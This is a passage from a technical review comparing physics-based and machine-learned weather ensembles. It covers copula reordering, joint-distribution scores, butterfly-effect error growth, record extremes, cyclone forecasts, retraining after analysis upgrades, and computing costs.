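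However, the standard Schaake shuffle ignores today's weather. Schefzik, Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting designed the method in *Uncertainty Quantification in Complex Simulation Models Using Ensemble Copula Coupling* (2013) partly to avoid this. Schefzik's *A similarity-based implementation of the Schaake shuffle* (2015) instead uses only past dates on which the ensemble forecast resembled today's.

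Neither source of order has proved clearly better. *Multivariate discrete copulas, with applications in probabilistic weather forecasting* (2015) describes a comparison in which the Schaake shuffle was usually better, but the ensemble had only 11 members, which gave ensemble copula coupling little information about the order. Later studies often found the two methods about equal.

Lakatos (2026), in *Score-optimized copula coupling for multivariate ensemble post-processing*, tested both on two-day forecasts from ECMWF's 50-member ensemble at German stations. For wind at 129 stations, EMOS alone improved the CRPS by 13 percent but made the variogram score significantly worse. The variogram score compares forecast and observed differences between pairs of stations, so it is sensitive to lost links between them. The best of the established methods was a Schaake shuffle that chooses past dates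 to suit the current corrected forecasts. The variogram score was 27 percent worse without any reordering than with this method.

Lakatos also proposed a method that directly searches for the best order. It starts with an order from past observations, swaps two ranks at one randomly chosen station, and keeps the swap if the joint scores for past forecasts improve. After 50,000 attempted swaps, it uses the resulting order for new forecasts. The method improved the variogram score by a further 5 to 8 percent over the best established method, for wind and for temperature.

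One version used the same fixed order every day from April to December and beat ensemble copula coupling, which took a new order each day from the current ensemble. At this short range, the day's ensemble seems to have added little to a well-chosen general pattern. The test somewhat favoured the new method, which had optimised the same scores that Lakatos used to judge it. No method did best on all the checks of joint calibration. The ensemble forecasts also came from a coarse grid, which gives neighbouring stations very similar values, so the ensemble's pattern may have been less realistic than the original model's. A week ahead, when a storm's position is uncertain, a fixed order would probably be a poorer substitute for the day's ensemble.

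## Do learned ensembles get joint patterns and error growth right?

Whether a river floods or a country runs short of electricity depends on the weather in many places at once. This is a strong reason to run an ensemble, because each member forecasts the weather in all those places together. It is a reason to prefer a physics model only if learned ensembles get the relationships between places wrong.

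Learned ensembles could easily get joint patterns wrong, because developers usually judge them by the CRPS at each place, which ignores the links between places. Critics also object that very small errors don't grow in learned models as they do in the atmosphere, which might make the ensemble's spread unreliable.

### Two scores for joint forecasts

The energy score extends the CRPS to several places. It uses the same formula, the mean distance from member to observation minus half the mean distance between members, but it treats the values at all the places as the coordinates of one point and measures straight-line distances between these points.

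The variogram score compares the differences between places. For one pair of stations, it is

(√|y₁ − y₂| − mean of √|x₁ − x₂| over the members)²

where y₁ and y₂ are the observations and x₁ and x₂ are a member's forecasts. The full score averages this over many pairs. Some versions use a power other than the square root. Lower is better for both scores.

Suppose two stations always have the same weather, with an equal chance of 0 or 4 mm of rain. In the first ensemble, half the members predict 0 mm at both stations and half predict 4 mm at both. The second ensemble has the right chance of rain at each station but treats the stations as independent, so a quarter of its members predict each of the four combinations. If 4 mm then falls at both stations, both ensembles have a CRPS of 1 at each station. The energy score is 1.41 for the first ensemble and 1.71 for the second. The variogram score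 is 0 for the first and 1 for the second, because half of the second ensemble's members predict a difference between the stations.

In less extreme cases, the problem can have little effect on the energy score. If the values at two stations are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, a forecast that treats them as independent has an energy score only 4 percent worse than the correct forecast's, but a variogram score more than four times as high.

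The variogram score also misses some errors. Adding 10 mm to every forecast at both stations leaves it unchanged, so evaluators need to use it alongside other scores. It also requires a lot of computation for a large map. *An Interpretable Low-Rank State-Space Model for Multi-Horizon Simulation* (2026) used only 512 grid cells, which form 130,816 pairs. The 542,080 grid points of AIFS ENS would form about 147 billion.

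### Sea level at eight stations

Howard and Barnes (2026), in *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?*, trained a diffusion model to forecast weekly sea level jointly at eight tide gauges on the US East Coast, from Maine to Key West. The training data covered 1993 to 2018, and the inputs summarised sea level, sea temperature and wind over a large region. The test used 184 starting dates from 2022 to 2025, with 500 members per forecast and lead times from two to twelve weeks. An ocean reanalysis supplied the true values.

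For comparison, Howard and Barnes drew 500 random samples from the same calendar week in the training years. The diffusion model had a better CRPS than these samples at every station and lead time. Its energy score was better at the shorter lead times and about equal at eight and twelve weeks, but its variogram score was worse at every lead time.

They then shuffled the members' values separately at each station, which keeps each station's distribution but destroys the links between stations. This barely affected the energy score but made the variogram score much worse. The original links therefore helped, but even with them the forecast scored worse than the random draws.

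The largest deficit was for Atlantic City and the Battery in New York, whose sea levels have a correlation of 0.98. The diffusion model seems to have linked them even more closely. Some pairs that included the southern stations had almost no deficit, so strengthening or weakening all the correlations equally wouldn't fix the problem.

The random draws are a harder benchmark than they sound, because they come from real past weeks with realistic links between stations, and little else may be predictable several weeks ahead. But a perfect forecast would never score worse than them on average, so the model's worse score is good evidence of a real fault. The model had only about 1,350 weeks of training data, so more data might have helped.

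### More data in Lorenz-96

Howard and Barnes trained diffusion models on a 40-variable version of Lorenz-96, using the equivalent of 0.7 to 170 years of data. Five days ahead, both the CRPS and the variogram score improved with more data, but the skill measured by the variogram score was always lower. Ten days ahead, the CRPS still improved with more data, while the variogram score stayed close to that of random draws. A simple linear regression showed much the same pattern.

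They also compared the diffusion model with two ensembles that started from perturbed states. One solved the true Lorenz-96 equations, and the other used a deterministic emulator, a network that always gives the same forecast from the same starting state. For forecasts five days ahead, the table gives the skill in the variogram score divided by the skill in the CRPS.

| Ensemble | Joint skill divided by marginal skill |
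|---|---|
| True equations, very small starting errors | 1.02 |
| True equations, same spread as the diffusion model | 0.91 |
| Diffusion model | 0.75 |
| Deterministic emulator, two sizes of starting error | 0.42–0.58 |

Howard and Barnes conclude that the problem comes from learned models, not from chaos, and that forecasters should keep using physics-based models alongside them. They also cite Slivinski and colleagues, who used learned models during data assimilation to estimate how errors at different places are related. The estimated relationships became so exaggerated that the forecasts failed.

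However, the ratio can fall below 1 even when the joint distribution is exactly right, because it also falls as the forecast becomes less certain. Suppose two stations vary independently, all the distributions are bell-shaped, and a perfect ensemble predicts 90 percent of the variance at each station. Compared with random draws, its CRPS is 68 percent better and its variogram score 70 percent better, a ratio of 1.03. If only half the variance is predictable, the improvements are 29 percent and 18 percent, a ratio of 0.62.

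This could explain much of the ten-day result, including why linear regression behaved the same way. It could also explain part of the difference between 0.91 and 0.75, since Howard and Barnes matched the two ensembles' spread but not their accuracy.

The comparison also favoured the physics-based ensemble, which had no model error because it used the same equations that generated the truth. No weather centre has such a model. A fairer test would have given the physics-based ensemble slightly wrong equations, as Sacco and colleagues did in their Lorenz-96 tests. The learned models were also very small compared with those that forecast the weather. The Lorenz-96 results are therefore weak evidence about GenCast or AIFS ENS, and the sea-level result is mainly a warning that an ensemble with a good CRPS can still get joint patterns wrong.

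### Joint patterns in the large systems

Alet and colleagues argue that FGN's design keeps it from getting the links between places wrong, even though it trains only on the CRPS at each point. Each member's random numbers apply to the whole globe, so the network can't easily vary the weather in one town independently of the next. It can more easily get each town's probabilities right by moving or strengthening whole weather systems. In most of the cases they examined, FGN had better joint distributions than GenCast, which trains on the whole weather map.

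GenCast itself predicted the combined output of groups of wind farms better than IFS ENS did, according to its developers. This is a more practical test of joint forecasts than the sea-level study, because the total output depends on the wind at several places at once.

Researchers can also train a network on a joint score. Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026), in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, trained three coarse versions of AIFS-CRPS. One used the almost fair CRPS, another the energy score for the whole globe, and the third an energy score for each point and its 16 nearest neighbours, with a small contribution from the global score. The global score was necessary because a purely local score can't detect wrong links between distant places.

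In forecasts for 2022, all three versions had broadly similar skill. The version trained on the neighbourhood score did somewhat better in the tropics, and the one trained on the global score did somewhat worse. Training on the CRPS therefore doesn't seem to have reduced the model's skill much, although the standard measures used here could miss some faults in the joint distribution. In separate tests, explicitly scoring different spatial scales made the forecast maps more realistic.

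Individual members can also look realistic. Lang and colleagues, who introduced AIFS-CRPS, found no visible blurring in its forecasts after ten days. In an early version, too much small-scale variability built up during the forecast and spread to larger scales, which made the pressure contours wiggly. That version added a predicted change to the previous weather map at each step, so slight errors left traces of old weather features behind. Lang and colleagues solved this by smoothing the previous map before adding the change.

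Some learned members are realistic at the scale of individual storms. *HRRRCast* (Abdi, Jankov and colleagues, 2025) describes a diffusion model for the United States with a 6 km grid. Its ensemble forecasts had sharper detail than single learned forecasts and placed storms better than the physics model it imitates. But the tests of the diffusion model covered only ten days in May 2024.

### Noise in the small-scale winds

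The most specific evidence against learned ensembles concerns winds at scales below about 400 km. *A spectral test of the butterfly effect and physical consistency* (Kim, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) compared GenCast with ECMWF's physics-based forecasts throughout 2021. *Good Forecast, Missing Physics*, an article about the study, reports that GenCast's spread grew realistically at the scale of highs, lows and typhoons.

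At smaller scales, GenCast's winds looked like random noise. Meteorologists can split the wind into a rotating part and a part that spreads out or converges. In GenCast the two parts became equally strong at these scales, as they would in pure noise. The noise also obscured the sharp edges of the jet stream. Kim and colleagues found similar noise in several versions of GenCast and in AIFS ENS.

Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, ran four learned ensembles with 50 members each for five days from 26 June 2021. The energy of small-scale winds fell during the forecast in IFS ENS but rose in GenCast and AIFS ENS. Those last two systems use random numbers that are unrelated from one point to the next, which may cause the excess energy. In FourCastNet 3, whose random numbers vary smoothly over the globe, the small-scale energy stayed roughly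 constant.

The fourth system, NeuralGCM-ENS, calculates large-scale motion with physical equations and uses a neural network for smaller processes. The equations made its small-scale wind energy change more realistically during the forecast, falling as it did in IFS ENS, but the energy was still too low overall.

It is less clear what the changes in energy mean. Chen and colleagues interpret the fall in IFS ENS as a transfer of energy to larger scales, while *Good Forecast, Missing Physics* attributes a similar fall to dissipation, the loss of energy through friction and mixing. The measurements show how much energy is at each scale, but not how it got there or where it went. IFS ENS is also an imperfect standard, because its small-scale energy falls systematically after a forecast starts, which doesn't happen in the real atmosphere.

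The noise is still a fault, and it could matter to someone who needs the wind at two sites 100 km apart. It has little effect on the CRPS because small scales contain only a small part of the wind's energy. Neither study tested FGN, whose global random numbers might avoid the problem.

### How tiny errors grow

The second objection concerns the butterfly effect. Meteorologists often use this term specifically to mean that the smallest errors grow fastest and so limit how far ahead anyone can forecast. Learned models, too, are sensitive to the starting state, but that is a more general property.

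Physics models suggest that a tiny error grows in three stages. It first grows in thunderstorms and other areas of heavy rain, where it can completely change the forecast clouds within 6 to 12 hours. Gravity waves (ripples in the atmosphere) and air flowing out of the storms then spread the error to larger scales. Finally, the error grows in high- and low-pressure systems, until after about two weeks even the largest weather patterns are unpredictable.

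If errors always doubled in the same time, each halving of the starting error would extend the forecast by one doubling time, and forecasts could reach arbitrarily far ahead. With the butterfly effect, each further halving extends the forecast by less than the one before.

Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tested Pangu-Weather. Tiny starting errors grew far too slowly in the model, which wrongly implied that forecasts could be extended indefinitely. But when the starting errors were as large as those in real forecasts, Pangu-Weather mostly agreed with physics models.

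In *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), Selz and Craig repeated the test with six learned models, including GenCast. They took differences between ECMWF analyses, shrank them to a thousandth of their normal size, and used them to start five forecasts. In their most detailed physics model, the typical wind difference between forecasts grew about 300-fold in 12 hours. None of the learned models consistently reproduced this process.

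In Pangu-Weather and Aurora, another learned model, tiny errors grew no faster than large ones. GenCast, GraphCast and two others showed some rapid growth, but it came from numerical noise rather than from rainy areas. These models usually run on graphics processors, whose limited precision produced rounding errors larger than the tiny starting errors. Two of the models lost their rapid growth completely when run on an ordinary processor.

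In this test, GenCast's members all received the same random numbers, so that only the starting errors could make them differ. The result therefore doesn't describe GenCast's normal ensemble, in which each member gets its own random numbers.

Chen and colleagues did use normal ensembles. In all four, the scale with the most spread became larger as the forecast went on, as it should. They write in their summary that learned models have difficulty reproducing rapid early growth at small scales, but their detailed results show this clearly only for NeuralGCM-ENS. At a scale of about 400 km, the other three started with about as much spread as IFS ENS, whose spread was already at its maximum there and so could not grow.

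### Why learned models miss the butterfly effect

Selz and Craig think the cause is the training data. The analyses differ from the true state of the atmosphere by about a thousand times as much as the tiny errors in their test, so a network can't learn from them what effect such small differences have. A well-trained network should therefore give nearly the same forecast from two nearly identical starting states.

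In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in networks trained on simulations, which have no analysis errors. The researchers attribute it to missing detail in the training data instead. To test this, they trained 12 networks with the same design on the two-scale version of Lorenz-96. Networks that saw only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, made accurate forecasts but lacked the butterfly effect. Networks that saw all the variables at every time step showed rapid error growth much like the butterfly effect, but their forecast errors were about seven times as large.

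This happens because a network can learn the average effect of the fast variables without simulating them. A network that does simulate them also introduces small errors in them that quickly spread to the slow variables.

A similar trade-off appears in Pangu-Weather, which has separate networks for different time steps. The network that advances 24 hours at a time made useful forecasts for 9.3 days but had no butterfly effect. In the one-hour network, tiny errors grew rapidly, but its forecasts were useful for only 2 days. This comparison is less convincing than the one in Lorenz-96, because the one-hour network has to run 24 times as often, which gives its ordinary errors more chances to accumulate. Pangu-Weather's designers meant the one-hour network only to fill in the hours between longer steps.

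### Do calibrated forecasts need the butterfly effect?

Failing to reproduce the butterfly effect probably doesn't matter for most of today's forecasts. Selz and Craig cite an estimate that the effect would become the main source of error growth only if starting errors fell to about a tenth of their current size. Sidik (2023) also explains in *AI meets its match* that the butterfly effect does not currently limit forecasts. A learned ensemble can also use random numbers to represent the effect of small-scale uncertainty, without simulating how each small error grows. On average, the spread of GenCast and FGN ensembles matches their errors well out to 15 days, even though GenCast failed the butterfly test.

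Studies of predictability do need realistic error growth. Suppose a government wants to know how much further ahead forecasts could reach if it paid for much better observations. Results from Pangu-Weather would suggest that better observations keep extending the range without limit, whereas the physics model that Selz and Craig used suggests a limit of about 12 to 13 days on their measure. They consider physics models more reliable for this question, and the noise in the learned models supports that view.

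It is harder to say what happens in unusual weather. Selz and Craig suggest that small-scale errors may matter much more during severe thunderstorms over North America, or when a tropical cyclone turns into a mid-latitude storm. Both can make forecasts much worse far downstream. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also leave open whether the missing growth harms probability forecasts several weeks ahead. Researchers would need to compare spread and error over many such cases to find out. But Selz and Craig's 2026 study and that of Chen and colleagues both started all their forecasts on the same day in June 2021.

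## Do learned methods hold up in extreme events and when their inputs change?

Physics-based members should do better than learned models and statistical corrections in unprecedented weather, because physical equations still apply there, while the other methods have to extend patterns from past cases. This advantage may be smaller in practice, because developers tune the approximate formulas in a physics model to observed weather. A neural network may also learn relationships between pressure, wind and heat that still hold in storms stronger than those it trained on.

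### Hiding the strongest cyclones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested this by hiding strong storms from a network during training. They used FourCastNet, an early learned model that produces one forecast from each starting state. They deleted the weather maps in the 1979 to 2015 ERA5 data in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this removed a quarter of the training data, including roughly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above. For comparison, they trained other networks on the full data, and on data with the same number of maps removed at random from those without strong cyclones.

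They then forecast 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached about Category 5, the highest category, in ERA5. There were five networks for each version of the data, and each made forecasts from 51 slightly different starting states.

The networks trained on strong cyclones predicted the storms' development fairly well, though they made them somewhat too weak. The networks trained without strong cyclones barely forecast pressures below 980 hPa, while the actual storms fell below 970 hPa. If a storm was already stronger than any in their training data when the forecast started, these networks weakened it. Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 km/h in a day in 2023, yet all the forecasts from these networks had it weakening at first.

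The spread of the runs for Lee gave no sign of the failure, because every run stayed above 980 hPa for five days. Average scores would not have revealed it either, because the networks predicted global weather and cyclone tracks about as well as the others did.

Networks trained without strong cyclones from just one ocean forecast that ocean's strong cyclones much better than networks trained without any strong cyclones. For three of the 13 storms in the western Pacific, their forecasts were about as good as those of the network trained on the full data. Strong mid-latitude storms in the training data did not help, even though their pressure was just as low, because different physical processes drive them. FourCastNet could therefore apply what it had learned about strong tropical cyclones in one ocean to another, but it could not learn to forecast them from weaker cyclones alone.

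Sun and colleagues expect other learned models to have the same limitation because they learn in a similar way. But they tested only one model, which was not trained to produce an ensemble. The gap between the training data and the test storms was also much wider than the one a real forecaster faces, since several cyclones a year reach Category 5 and real training data include them.

### Record heat, cold and wind

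Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, looked instead for weather that broke records after the training period. For each calendar month and each land grid point outside Antarctica, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. Weather in 2020 broke these records 162,751 times for heat, 32,991 times for cold and 53,345 times for wind, counting each grid point and time separately.

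Zhang and colleagues compared three learned models that produce single forecasts, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution single forecast at the time. Over the whole year the learned models mostly had smaller errors than HRES, but for record-breaking cases HRES was better at almost every lead time. The same happened in 2018. The learned models predicted too few records, and they made the hot ones too cool and the cold ones too warm. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. They concluded that the models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data.

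However, even a perfect forecast of the average would have errors that grow in this way. Suppose that on certain days the possible temperatures follow a bell curve with a mean of 38 degrees and a standard deviation of 2, and the record is 40. A model that minimises squared error should forecast 38 every time. Its forecast would be too low by an average of 3 degrees when the temperature breaks the record and 4.7 degrees when it passes 42, even though nothing caps the model's forecasts. A perfect ensemble would give a 16 percent chance of a record on each of the days in this example.

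Selecting extreme outcomes can mislead, so Zhang and colleagues added tests that also count false alarms, and HRES still did better. But their main comparison used ERA5 as the truth for the learned models and ECMWF's operational analysis as the truth for HRES. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid with the same truth for every model. In two-day forecasts of heat and cold records in ERA5, all three learned models had smaller errors than HRES when measured against ERA5, and larger errors when measured against the operational analysis. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors against both. The wind result is therefore good evidence of a weakness in these three models, while the temperature result depends on which analysis is taken as the truth.

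### Learned ensembles beyond the record

Zhang and colleagues expected learned ensembles to have similar trouble with record-breaking events, because the ensembles train on the same past weather. The team is now testing this, according to Physics World. Two other groups published tests in October 2026.

In Wessel and colleagues' study of record heat in 2022, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen had better Brier scores than IFS ENS when measured against the operational analysis or weather stations. The table compares how the ensembles handled records in the operational analysis. The middle column gives the share of records that were hotter than every ensemble member predicted, across lead times from 12 hours to five days. The last column is the number of records that occurred divided by the number the ensemble predicted on average three days ahead, so a value above 1 means the ensemble's probabilities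 were too low.

| Ensemble | Records hotter than every member | Records that occurred, divided by records predicted |
|---|---|---|
| IFS ENS | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| IFS ENS after EMOS correction | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 0.94–0.96 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 0.97 |

The physics-based ensemble, IFS ENS, most often failed to predict a record. When London broke its temperature record on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than every IFS ENS member had forecast, even 12 hours ahead. The learned ensembles, particularly WeatherGen, gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one.

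EMOS captured as many records as the learned ensembles did, but partly because it predicted too many. It improved the Brier score by 14 percent, clearly less than either learned ensemble did. Wessel and colleagues blame the bell curve, which gives too much probability to very high temperatures. They had also fitted the correction to forecasts from 2018 and 2019, before later changes to the physics model, which may have contributed.

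The learned ensembles looked less impressive when checked against weather stations. About half of the station records were above all members of the learned ensembles, compared with 62 to 63 percent for IFS ENS.

Some of this heat was no more extreme than what was already in WeatherNext 2's training data, which ran to 2021, because Wessel and colleagues defined a record as anything above the 1979–2017 maximum. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this by taking the records from 1979 to 2021 and testing the models on new records set in 2022. They tested WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast (another learned ensemble) and GenCast-mini (a smaller GenCast). Their main score was a version of the CRPS that counts only the part of the distribution beyond the old record.

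With ERA5 as the truth, all four systems had better scores than IFS ENS for heat and cold records at every lead time. Two days ahead, the improvement was 18 to 34 percent for heat and 34 to 41 percent for cold. By ten days it had shrunk to 2 to 10 percent for heat and 9 to 17 percent for cold. For wind, three of the systems did 16 to 19 percent better than IFS ENS at two days, but GenCast-mini did 29 percent worse.

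Van Velthoven and colleagues then moved the thresholds further beyond the records, in steps based on the year-to-year standard deviation of the monthly extremes at each place. At two standard deviations beyond the heat record, the learned ensembles' lead over IFS ENS in two-day forecasts grew to between 55 and 62 percent. This is limited evidence that they can extrapolate, because only 28 cases were that hot and IFS ENS had predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred. The learned ensembles gained mostly by raising fewer false alarms, and in the 28 cases three of the four did worse than IFS ENS.

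The result for extreme cold is more convincing. In 203 cases equally far beyond the cold record, all four learned ensembles did better than IFS ENS on the events that happened. WeatherNext 2 had an average score of 0.38 degrees, compared with 0.74 for IFS ENS.

The results again depended on which dataset was used as truth. IFS ENS may have raised so many false alarms because its model's climate differs slightly from that of ERA5, which was used to define the records. Against the operational analysis, the three systems trained only on ERA5 were generally worse than IFS ENS at the threshold set by the old heat record, but mostly better at thresholds further above it.

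These tests also used the 2022 version of IFS ENS, which had an 18 km grid and did not yet use SPP, while WeatherNext 2 is a newer system, so they are weak evidence about how today's ensembles compare. But if learned ensembles' forecasts had a hard limit near past local records, they should have done badly against any version of IFS ENS, and for temperature they mostly didn't.

This is consistent with the cyclone experiment. A temperature of 40 degrees was new for London but ordinary for southern Spain, and these networks train on data from the whole globe. FourCastNet could likewise predict strong cyclones in an ocean where it had no examples of them, as long as it had some from elsewhere. Weather that is new everywhere would be a harder test, and performance on local records is only weak evidence of how the networks would handle it.

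### Where cyclones go and how strong they get

ECMWF's learned forecasts are much better than its physics-based ones at predicting a tropical cyclone's path. But Haiden and Chevallier report that in 2025 the learned forecasts generally had larger errors in intensity, because they made the storms too weak. A cyclone's path depends mainly on large-scale winds, which are not rare, while its strongest winds blow in a ring around the centre that is too narrow for a 30 km grid to represent well.

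Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found a similar pattern in other learned ensembles. For about 90 percent of 41 cyclones in 2025, FGN gave a higher probability to the storm's actual position than IFS ENS did. The operational version of GenCast beat IFS ENS on this measure for 78 percent. These scores exclude ensemble members in which the tracking program found no matching storm, but FGN also had fewer of those than IFS ENS.

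Both learned systems usually produced weaker peak winds than the operational analysis, while IFS ENS was within 10 percent of it. Their rank histograms also showed calibration errors. Chalumeau and colleagues point out that ERA5 underestimates the strongest cyclone winds, and the learned systems' storm strengths stayed close to those in ERA5 even after further training on operational analyses. The weak winds therefore seem to come at least partly from the training data.

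Learned models have the same problem with storms outside the tropics. *Northern hemisphere midlatitude cyclone intensity biases in machine learning weather prediction models* tracked more than 1,000 of these storms in the winter of 2023–24. Seven learned models predicted the tracks about as well as ECMWF's physics model, but their errors in central pressure averaged more than 5 hPa after ten days.

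Google DeepMind's cyclone forecasts are an important exception. The US National Hurricane Center checks every forecast against its post-season best estimate of each storm's position and strongest wind. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the 2025 results, including those for the mean of Google's ensemble.

In the Atlantic, Google's model had slightly smaller track errors than the center's official forecasts up to three days ahead. At four and five days, ECMWF's physics-based model was nearly as accurate as Google's. In the eastern Pacific, Google's model beat the official track forecasts and every other model or combination of models from two to five days ahead.

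It was also the best single model for intensity in the Atlantic, where the official forecasts were about as good at most lead times. In the eastern Pacific, it led the individual models for the first two days, after which regional physics-based hurricane models did better. ECMWF's physics-based model had little or no intensity skill in the Atlantic and none in the Pacific. A model with no skill does no better than a simple statistical forecast based on how past storms behaved. AIFS did just as badly as ECMWF's physics-based model, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026).

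Google's model probably succeeded because it was trained on cyclone records as well as analyses. Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) reports that the training data included about 45 years of these records, which contain estimates of each storm's actual strength. The analyses smooth out that strength. *AI extends lead time for global tropical cyclone forecasts*, Google's paper on its WeatherNext Cyclones system, describes the same combination of data. In tests on storms from 2023 to 2025, the system's forecasts of track, intensity and size were as accurate as those that leading operational models made a day or more later.

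Hurricane Melissa, one of three Category 5 Atlantic storms in 2025, struck Jamaica that October. NOAA found Google's track forecasts comparable to or slightly better than its hurricane center's official ones, and considerably better than those of any other single model. The training records already included Category 5 storms, so Melissa was a less severe test than the one FourCastNet failed.

Comparisons with a weaker physics model can exaggerate a learned model's lead. TechSpot's *Google AI weather model outperforming US supercomputer forecasts* reported preliminary average five-day track errors in the Atlantic of 306 km for Google's model and 667 km for the GFS, the main US global model. But the hurricane center ranked the GFS among the worst track models that season.

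A single season is also a small sample, and Google's forecasts were missing for the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific. But its model again predicted tracks more accurately than any other public model up to 6 September 2026, according to preliminary figures in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). These results cover only the ensemble mean, which can't show when members split into groups with different paths, as those of IFS ENS did for Typhoon Bualoi in 2025.

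### When the analyses change

A learned model can also get worse in ordinary weather if the analyses it starts from change. This happened with ECMWF's Cycle 50r1 upgrade in May 2026. The upgrade introduced a new ocean and sea-ice model and began estimating the states of the atmosphere, ocean and ice together. It also treats snow on sea ice more realistically, which changes the temperature just above the ice.

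*Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how ECMWF adapted AIFS Single and AIFS ENS, which both did worse with the new analyses. ECMWF had only five months of analyses from early versions of the upgrade. It first tried a final round of training on these data alone, but the model either fitted the five months too closely or failed to learn the new conditions, depending on how strongly each example could change the network. Mixing the new analyses with the older operational ones in the last steps of training worked better, and ECMWF used that method for version 2.

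To see what users would notice, Chantry and colleagues compared the new AIFS Single, started from the new analyses, with the old version, started from the old analyses. They judged each against the set of analyses it started from, for January to March 2026. The new version's forecasts were mostly better in the first five days, but its errors in Arctic near-surface temperature were up to 30 percent larger. They conclude that the network had not fully learned how the new treatment of snow affects temperature. Near-surface temperature forecasts also worsened in the tropics, because of changes in how the ocean and atmosphere interact.

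Part of the 30 percent may come from comparing the forecasts with different analyses, since temperatures in the new analyses could be harder to predict. When both versions started from the new analyses and were compared with them, version 2 did better, so the retraining helped.

AIFS ENS also had its largest losses in the Arctic, but when checked against temperature observations there, it still generally gave better forecasts than the upgraded physics-based ensemble. Thermometers are scarce on sea ice, where the analyses changed most, so this comparison can't rule out a larger problem over the ice. It does show that a learned ensemble can have a large error relative to an analysis without being worse than the physics-based one.

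Retraining a learned model can be quick. Sun and colleagues needed about a week on four graphics processors to train one copy of FourCastNet from scratch. For AIFS, the main difficulty was the shortage of data. Five months of data don't cover all the seasons, and Chantry and colleagues expect version 3 to improve with a longer record.

Physics-based systems have similar problems. ECMWF took 18 months to correct the excess of extreme winds caused by its 2024 upgrade, and statistical corrections also go out of date when the model changes. But a physics model can at least use a new description of sea ice without past examples of its effects.

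Learned models can also gradually lose their advantage over physics models. In September 2025, ECMWF estimated their lead over its physics model at about a third of a day for large-scale weather, and noted that the lead tends to shrink unless developers retrain the learned models on more recent analyses. This may be partly because the physics model keeps improving while a learned model stays the same.

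### A warming climate

Global warming makes unfamiliar weather more common. In a stable climate, hot and cold records should be about equally frequent, but Zhang and colleagues counted nearly five times as many hot records as cold ones in 2020. Van Velthoven and colleagues cite projections that future records will break the old ones by larger margins.

The evidence suggests that learned models can cope with a few years of warming. GenCast-mini, trained only on data up to 2018, still did better than IFS ENS on heat records in 2022 when scored against ERA5. Sun and colleagues also cite a study by Rackow and colleagues, which found that learned models kept fairly robust short-range skill under climate change.

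A weather model only has to handle the warming since it was last trained, and developers can limit that warming by retraining the model often. Retraining can't do the same for a projection of how hot London could get in 2080, because the relevant weather hasn't happened yet.

Regular retraining also won't help with a kind of storm that has never occurred anywhere. Both Zhang and colleagues and Sun and colleagues suggest using physics-based models to simulate such storms and adding the simulations to the training data. The learned forecasts would depend on how accurately those models simulate storms that nobody has observed.

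## What each method costs when everything it depends on is counted

A learned ensemble takes far less computing to run than a physics-based one. Forecasters can use the difference to save money or to run more members, so its value depends partly on how much extra members improve a forecast.

### What extra members buy

For everyday weather, extra members help very little beyond the first few dozen. The CRPS is the mean distance from member to observation minus half the mean distance between members. In a calibrated ensemble the observation behaves like one more member, so on average it is as far from a member as two different members are from each other. Call that distance D. The second term also counts each member paired with itself, at a distance of zero. An ensemble of M members has M² pairs, of which M are self-pairs, so the mean distance between members is only D(1 − 1/M). The expected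 score is

D − ½D(1 − 1/M) = ½D(1 + 1/M)

An unlimited ensemble would score ½D. An ensemble of 10 members would score 10 percent worse and one of 50 members 2 percent worse, so even 1,000 members would improve on 50 by less than 2 percent.

Rare events require larger ensembles. If a destructive storm has a 1 percent chance, there is about a 60 percent chance (0.99⁵⁰) that none of 50 members contains it. If protection costs 0.5 percent of the possible loss, it is worth buying whenever the storm's chance is above 0.5 percent. A user who estimated that chance by counting members would therefore wrongly go without protection about 60 percent of the time. With 1,000 members, at least one would almost certainly contain the storm, and the estimated chance would typically be off by 0.3 percentage points instead of 1.4.

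### Where the thousandfold saving comes from

ECMWF runs its physics-based ensemble four times a day, with 51 members, a 9 km grid and 137 vertical levels. *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (Polichtchouk, Lang and colleagues, 2026) gives the time step as 450 seconds, so a 15-day forecast takes 2,880 steps. A 9 km grid has roughly 6 million columns, so each member calculates conditions in more than 800 million grid boxes at every step. AIFS ENS covers the same 15 days in 60 steps, with 13 levels and about 540,000 columns.

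When AIFS ENS became operational, ECMWF (2025) reported that it produces forecasts over 10 times faster than the physics-based system and uses about a thousandth of the energy. A single forecast takes less than a minute on one graphics processor (GPU), according to ECMWF's user guide. At that rate, running 51 members four times a day takes less than three and a half GPU-hours.

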